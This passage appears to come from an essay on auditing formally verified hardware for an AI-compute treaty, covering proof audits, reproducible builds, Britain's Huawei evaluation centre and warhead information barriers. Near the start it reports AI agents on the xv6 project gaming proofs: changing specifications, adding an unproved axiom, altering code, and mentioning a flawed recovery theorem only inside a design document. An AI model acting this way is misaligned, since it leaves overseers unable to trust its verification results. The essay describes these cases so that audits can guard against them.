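weakened   device signs "W complied"  and  measured(W) = operations(W)
           implies  operations(W) < limit
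```

The weakened theorem assumes that the measurement is right, so it is true even if the device misses 90% of the work, and a checker would accept its proof. An AI working for one of the states could weaken a theorem this way deliberately, but it can also happen without hostile intent, as the xv6 project found.

| What agents did on xv6 | Why the checker did not object | Protection |
|---|---|---|
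| They changed functions' specifications to make the proofs easier. | The proofs matched the new specifications. | Keep specifications in separate files that the proving agents may not change. |
| One changed the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom to get around a bug it had not noticed. | The checker accepts axioms as given. | List every axiom after each run, and compare the code's hash. |
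| They left a theorem about recovery from power cuts that assumed a fresh disk at every restart. | The theorem was true, but it did not cover a real power cut. | Have people read the final theorem and all its assumptions. |

An agent had recorded the problem with the recovery theorem in a long design document. The researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

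Agents can still write most of the smaller specifications inside a proof. In the xv6 project, each function had its own specification, but the final theorem did not mention them. If two of them conflicted, the checker rejected the final proof. Treaty parties could let agents write these smaller specifications and leave the final theorem, its definitions, and its hardware model to people.

### Leaving code unproved

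AI also makes it riskier to skip the proof. During the seL4 verification, researchers found 144 bugs in the C code, about one for every 52 lines, after testing and student projects had found 16. At that rate, 15,000 lines of new trusted code would contain almost 290 bugs, and at xv6's rate about 23. Most might be harmless, but one exploitable bug would be enough for a state that wants to cheat.

Logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, are getting easier to find. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. A treaty device that approves a forbidden workload has this kind of bug, and a proof that its code never crashes would not rule it out.

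Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that developers should prove vulnerabilities absent instead of racing to patch each one. Galois sells formal verification, but the argument is especially strong for a treaty device, because the inspected party can search the published code in private, test what it finds on its own devices, and tell nobody, whereas an ordinary software company can hope that a friendly researcher will report a flaw. Code in permanent memory is the most exposed, because it will have to withstand AI systems developed after the parties approve it.

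## Having rival states audit the code

Before a treaty device goes into a data center, each state has to satisfy itself that the device does what the other side promises, whoever wrote the code and paid for the proofs. An audit could take five steps:

1. The two states agree on the specification and test it with examples of their own. No later step can repair a wrong specification.
2. The auditors read the list of assumptions. It covers every axiom and unproved lemma, the model of the hardware, and any tool that they have to take on faith.
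3. They re-run the proofs on their own machines, with a proof checker that they chose or wrote.
4. They read the code that no proof covers, such as assembly and start-up code.
5. They confirm that the device runs the code they audited.

In guidelines for nuclear inspection equipment, Geelhood (2001) asked for commented source code, the compiled program, build instructions, copies of the compilers and explanations of the algorithms. Treaty parties would now add the specification, the proofs and a list of their assumptions. The auditors should have the proof tool print that list instead of relying on the other side's documentation, which can be wrong, as documentation was in the libcrux case.

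The last step needs a *reproducible build*, in which the same source code and compiler always produce the same bytes. Each state can then compile the code itself and check that the result matches the file on the device. Geelhood also recommended choosing equipment at random for detailed inspection and testing duplicates in private. For example, the inspected party could deliver devices in pairs, and the inspecting party could toss a coin to decide which to install and which to take apart. A party that altered one device in each of ten pairs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection. This figure assumes that the laboratory can recognize an altered device, which is true of firmware but doubtful for silicon.

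### How long the reading takes

A common rule of thumb for careful code inspection is about 150 lines an hour. The table applies this rate to line counts from earlier sections and to seL4's abstract specification, which had about 4,900 lines in 2009.

| Material | Lines | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's abstract specification, 2009 | 4,900 | 33 hours |
| seL4's C code, 2009 | 8,700 | 58 hours |
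| All the trusted code of the example treaty device | 15,000 | 100 hours |
| seL4's proofs | About 1 million | 6,700 hours |
| The AI-written proofs of xv6 | 1.6 million | 10,700 hours |
| Claude's proofs for 123 libraries | 180 million | 1.2 million hours |

Nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof checker verifies them. One person would need nearly four years to read seL4's proofs and more than 600 years to read Claude's.

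Reading all the device's code once would take one person 100 hours, though that estimate uses a reading rate from ordinary software, where nobody is trying to fool the reader. Ten readers from each state would need 2,000 hours in total, which is still practical for a treaty, but nobody can say how many flaws they would miss.

Reading seL4's specification instead of its C code saves only about 25 hours, and the specification takes longer than the code for someone who reads mathematical notation at half the normal speed. But the specification leaves an auditor less to think about. To find a flaw in the C, an auditor must track pointers and ask whether some sequence of kernel calls could corrupt the kernel's memory. With the specification, the auditor asks only whether each call should be allowed to do what it does, because the proof covers the rest. Auditors who mainly care about isolation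 can read just the policy for the five-component device, a one-page list of which components may send data to which others.

The unproved parts need the closest reading. seL4 has 340 lines of Arm assembly, plus 1,200 lines of boot code that its original proof left out, and DICE* has 853 unproved lines. One person could read these roughly 2,400 lines in about 16 hours, so the states could have dozens of people read them several times.

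Cankaya treats foreign software as untrusted, even after inspection, unless someone can formally verify it. Britain's experience with Huawei supports this standard.

### What a state without proof experts can check

Re-running the proofs and comparing a compiled file with the one on the device are mostly mechanical, so any competent programming team could do both. The team could also compare the list of assumptions with the previous version's, demand an explanation for each addition, and test the specification with its own test cases and by planting faults in the code.

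The team could not easily notice a requirement missing from the formal definitions, or a definition that differs slightly in meaning from the treaty text. To find such errors, a state would have to borrow experts from a neutral country, or ask several unrelated AI systems to explain each definition and then compare the answers.

A smaller state might also rely on the rivalry between the auditors. Aarne and Petrie point out that if two blocs supply redundant parts, countries outside both can trust the device as long as they believe the blocs are not colluding. The same reasoning applies to audits, since neither the United States nor China would knowingly approve a backdoor that served the other. Their audits offer less assurance against a flaw that both would like to keep, such as one that exposes third countries' data centers.

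### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the Chinese company's telecommunications equipment for British networks. A treaty might need similar arrangements. Huawei owned the Centre and supplied the source code, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the technical work. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering and found no major concerns.

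At the end of 2018 the Centre had 38 staff. That year it completed 39 product evaluations, about one per employee, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Hiring was difficult because few people had both the skills and the clearance. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a skeptical blog post, repeats hearsay that the Centre struggled to attract good software engineers because industry paid more, though the Board called the Centre's researchers world-class.

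Even so, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks. Part of the reason was that nobody could show that the code the Centre examined was the code running in British networks. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the Centre only a subset of its source code. When headquarters delivered the code again in 2017, every new package was larger. Huawei's engineers also could not compile a product twice and get the same result. After a great deal of work on four products, they managed it for one.

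No British operator had been able to install that version by the 2019 report, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not use. The Centre had found that Huawei's build process made it hard to match the source code to the product. The virtual machines that compiled the code contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the compilers were out of date and did not always produce the same output. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted that even a match would not show the quality of the source or the product.

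The quality was poor. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, in four different versions, as well as 304 partial copies. A later version had only six full copies, but it still contained code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some of them dating from 2006. The Centre also looked at functions that copy memory. The safe ones take the size of the destination and refuse to write past its end. More than 600 of about 5,600 direct calls used unsafe ones, despite Huawei's own coding rules. Some of the code that looked safe was not, because of definitions like this one, in shortened form:

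```c
#define SAFE_COPY(to, size, from, n)  memcpy(to, from, n)
```

A programmer who writes `SAFE_COPY` supplies the size of the destination, but the compiler replaces the line with an ordinary copy that ignores that size. The Board thought developers might in some cases be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. A person reading the code could easily overlook the replacement, but a proof of memory safety would fail because the proof tool works on the code after the replacement.

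The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) went further, announcing that the 2019 report had confirmed its technology had no backdoors. The report doesn't support that claim, because the Centre could not confirm that the code it had read matched the code running on equipment in use, and an accidental bug can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate one.

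Progress was slow. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the Centre had matched eight product builds to their source code, but only as a special project, not as a routine result of Huawei's process. Four British operators were using five different versions of the 5G base station. Because Huawei could not show that these belonged to a global product line, the Centre could not benefit from analysis done abroad. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that Huawei had fixed many individual problems but that quality had not improved overall during 2020.

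By then American trade restrictions had disrupted the arrangement. Sanctions covered the Centre itself, because Huawei's British subsidiary owned it, and delayed some of its test equipment. Huawei and the NCSC had to move the Centre into a separate company. In July 2020, after reviewing new American export rules, the British government decided that Huawei equipment must be removed from 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC feared the rules would prevent the Centre from giving enough assurance about some products. Treaty auditors would need an exemption from the parties' sanctions, or a trade dispute could end the audits.

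Most of the Centre's technical difficulties came from the size of the code, its many versions and the disorderly build process. Treaty parties can avoid these by keeping the device's code small, running one version everywhere and refusing to start an audit until both sides can reproduce the build. The Centre described many of the build problems in a 2016 report, more than five years after it opened, and Huawei rejected the findings at the time. Auditors should therefore test the fifth step of an audit first, on a trial version.

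### Devices for inspecting warheads

Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, because its equipment had to satisfy two hostile governments at once. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. An information barrier, by contrast, handles secret data about the warhead itself. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) treats protecting that data as the more important requirement and concludes that the host country must supply the device. As Alexander Glaser of Princeton explained in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design the machine to always show a green light.

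Designers have tried to make information barriers easy for the inspector to examine. The table draws on a review by Kütt and Glaser.

| Device | Processor | Software | Main step toward simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, from the late 1980s | 16-bit Intel 186 and an FPGA | Custom | No general-purpose operating system |
| TRIS, 2001 | Two 32-bit computers | Custom programs on ROM-DOS | Secret and public data on separate computers |
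| UK–Norway Initiative, from 2007 | 8-bit microcontroller | Custom and open-source | Published circuit diagrams and code |
| Kütt and Glaser's device, 2019 | 8-bit 6502 | About 4,000 bytes, and the Apple IIe's built-in code | A processor that outsiders have mapped completely |

TRIS, from the US laboratory Sandia, compares a weapon's gamma rays with a stored template. Its *red* computer handles the secret measurements, and its *black* computer runs the keypad and display. The two communicate by light through pinholes in a steel plate that separates them. Once a measurement begins, they exchange only whole numbers, each of which stands for a fixed command or message, so the red computer can send "template confirmed" but not a spectrum. The host and the inspector each contribute a random number to the key that signs the template, so neither can work out the key alone.

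The inspector checks the software with a *keyed hash*, a fingerprint that depends on both the data and a key:

1. Before the inspection, the inspector chooses a key and runs the hash on an identical device with firmware known to be correct.
2. At the site, the inspector types the same key into the host's device.
3. The device hashes its start-up code, operating system and application programs with that key, and shows the result.
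4. The inspector compares the two results.

The host cannot store the right answer in advance because it does not know the key. But the device computes its own hash, so altered firmware with a spare copy of the original could hash the copy and give the right answer. The makers put the programs on chips that nobody can rewrite inside the device, and a ten-minute scan of the welds shows whether anyone has opened the steel case. This protection works only if the chips were correct when the case was sealed. The first TRIS also had a logic chip whose contents the software check did not cover, according to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation System* (2010). The inspected party in an AI treaty could exploit a similar gap, so auditors should account for every byte of memory on the device.

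The inspector had to have access to all the source code of TRADS, a related Sandia device. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) interprets this as ruling out proprietary software, though TRIS ran ROM-DOS, a commercial operating system. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* (2002) also requires the design to be unclassified so that the parties can share it, even though the measurements are secret. Likewise, the code of an AI treaty device should contain no secrets, and the only secrets should be the keys that each device holds.

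The UK–Norway Initiative was the first of these efforts to include a state without nuclear weapons. It produced one prototype that detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and another that measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Anyone can download the software and circuit diagrams, but the electronics are modern commercial parts.

Kütt and Glaser had met the same limit. Their first device, from 2015, ran open-source software under Linux on a proprietary processor. For the second they went back to the 6502, which reduced the code as well as the circuits. The program uses only whole-number arithmetic and sorts each gamma ray into one of 256 energy levels. It merges the levels into 12 groups, adds up the differences from the template, and passes the object if the sum is below an agreed threshold. If an average instruction takes two bytes, the program has about 2,000 instructions,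 which one person could read in under two working days. They were considering storing the program on punched cards instead of memory chips, so that both sides could see it, and using X-ray microscopy to confirm that the processor matches the known design.

None of this led to a device that both sides accepted. CIVET got as far as exercises and demonstrations inside the US government, which Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier (1999) describe in *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors mostly checked that a neutron detector responded to a test source and examined little or none of its software. Sandia is still developing the idea. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps the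 split between red and black computers. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* still describes each party's trust in the measuring system as a major challenge.

The thirty-year failure is a serious warning, but the problem may be easier than it suggests. No treaty required such a device, so governments never had to decide whether one was good enough. The designers also relied on reading and testing the software, without the formal proofs that are now practical. Trusting the chips, however, would be much the same problem for an AI treaty.

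### An existing design or a new one

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with a better-than-nothing standard based on existing technology. In the long term, it could establish trust in an existing design or have the parties create a new one together. Another option is to use redundant parts from rival suppliers.

Aarne and Petrie expect commercial security chips to disappoint. Manufacturers designed the chips to resist weaker attackers, rushed them to market, and often tied them closely to proprietary processors. Open projects such as OpenTitan, seL4 and Caliptra avoid most of these problems, and governments could easily add to their limited budgets. By building on these projects, the parties would save years of work and inherit the existing proofs and the experience of many outside users.

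Rival states may still suspect that someone planted a subtle weakness at the design stage, as in the dispute over the constants in American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest a detailed international review in which reviewers look for an innocent reason behind every design choice. Reviewers may not find one for some choices, because programmers often pick a buffer size or message format out of habit, and years later nobody remembers why.

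In a joint design, the engineers record the reasons for their choices as they go. If one side proposes an unusual format, the other can ask why the usual one won't do, and the proposal fails if there is no good answer. Aarne and Petrie think that this would make a hidden backdoor much harder to introduce, and that the most suspicious states may accept only a joint design.

A joint design takes longer, and its new code has no record of surviving attacks. It also loses the main attraction of the 6502, whose designers didn't know how it would later be used, because every engineer on a joint project knows what the device is for. A state could send a skilled engineer to propose design choices that can each be justified but together create a weakness.

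For most of the code, the parties would probably do better to adopt an existing open design and justify only the changes. They could choose a release published before the negotiations began, when a backdoor aimed at this treaty was less likely, and examine every later change line by line. The monitoring rules and the update check have no mature counterpart to adopt, so the parties would have to write those together. Aarne and Petrie divide the work similarly, but for a different reason. They consider firmware and the processor's logical design suitable for checking after they are designed, because formal methods apply to them, and the tamper-proof casing better suited to joint design.

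### Auditors who keep flaws to themselves

An audit depends on auditors reporting the flaws they find, but a state's auditors may instead pass this information to their own intelligence service. From 2012 the Huawei centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that British operators could protect themselves first. The HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed that this had happened in 2019. The delay was reasonable for Britain, but under a treaty the same exception would let one state know about a flaw for months while the other did not.

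Whether a state reports a flaw depends on whom the flaw hurts. The inspecting party wants to fix flaws that let the other side fake compliance, and the inspected party wants to fix flaws that leak its secrets. One side can keep a flaw secret if it benefits from the flaw and finds it, and the side the flaw hurts misses it. If each side has an independent chance *p* of finding a given flaw, the probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% when *p* is 50% and 9% when *p* is 90%.

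Additional auditors help if they are good enough. With three neutral teams that each have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, the 25% falls to about 3%. But if the flaw is so obscure that the victim and the neutral teams each find it only one time in ten, while the state that benefits finds it half the time, it survives with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%.

If both states install the same device, a flaw that one state could exploit in the other's device also leaves its own vulnerable. This gives both states a reason to report the flaws they find, though not a decisive one. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, even though American companies and agencies used the same software, until someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published the tool in 2017.

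Two auditing teams that work separately can also estimate how many flaws both have missed. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. It has therefore probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other. Before comparing lists, each team should give the other a hash of its list, so that neither can secretly drop an item after seeing the other's.

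A neutral body could also plant flaws in the trial version before the first audit. If a state reported nine out of ten planted flaws that would hurt it but only two out of ten that would help it, the other states would have good reason to suspect it of hiding flaws. This would work only before the code is published, because afterward the auditors could compare their copy with the public one.

The parties lose little by publishing the code, because the rival state already has it, and publication lets people with no reason to hide flaws read it. The Huawei centre's few dozen analysts were the only people outside the company reading its code for Britain. If every treaty device ran the same published version, a university in Brazil could find a flaw and every party would benefit. The parties could pay rewards for finding flaws and require that reports go to all of them at once, without the exception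 for national significance.

AI reviewers make frequent audits affordable, so companies, universities and small states could all scan each release. One scan is not enough, since most of the issues in MacDonald and colleagues' repeated scans turned up only once. Reviewers should use several unrelated models and continue until new scans stop finding anything. However, AI companies do not release their strongest models immediately, and a government may get access first. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find cryptographic weaknesses, and a state with such a model could find flaws that every public scan had missed. The parties could ask the companies to run their best models on the code and send the results to both states, although each state would probably doubt that the other's companies had sent everything.

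A proof makes the audit less dependent on the rival's honesty. If a theorem rules out false reports of compliance, the rival cannot find a flaw in the proved code that would cause one and keep it secret, however good its auditors or AI models are. Any such flaw it withholds must be in the specification, the assumptions, the unproved code or the chip, so neutral auditors should spend most of their time on those.
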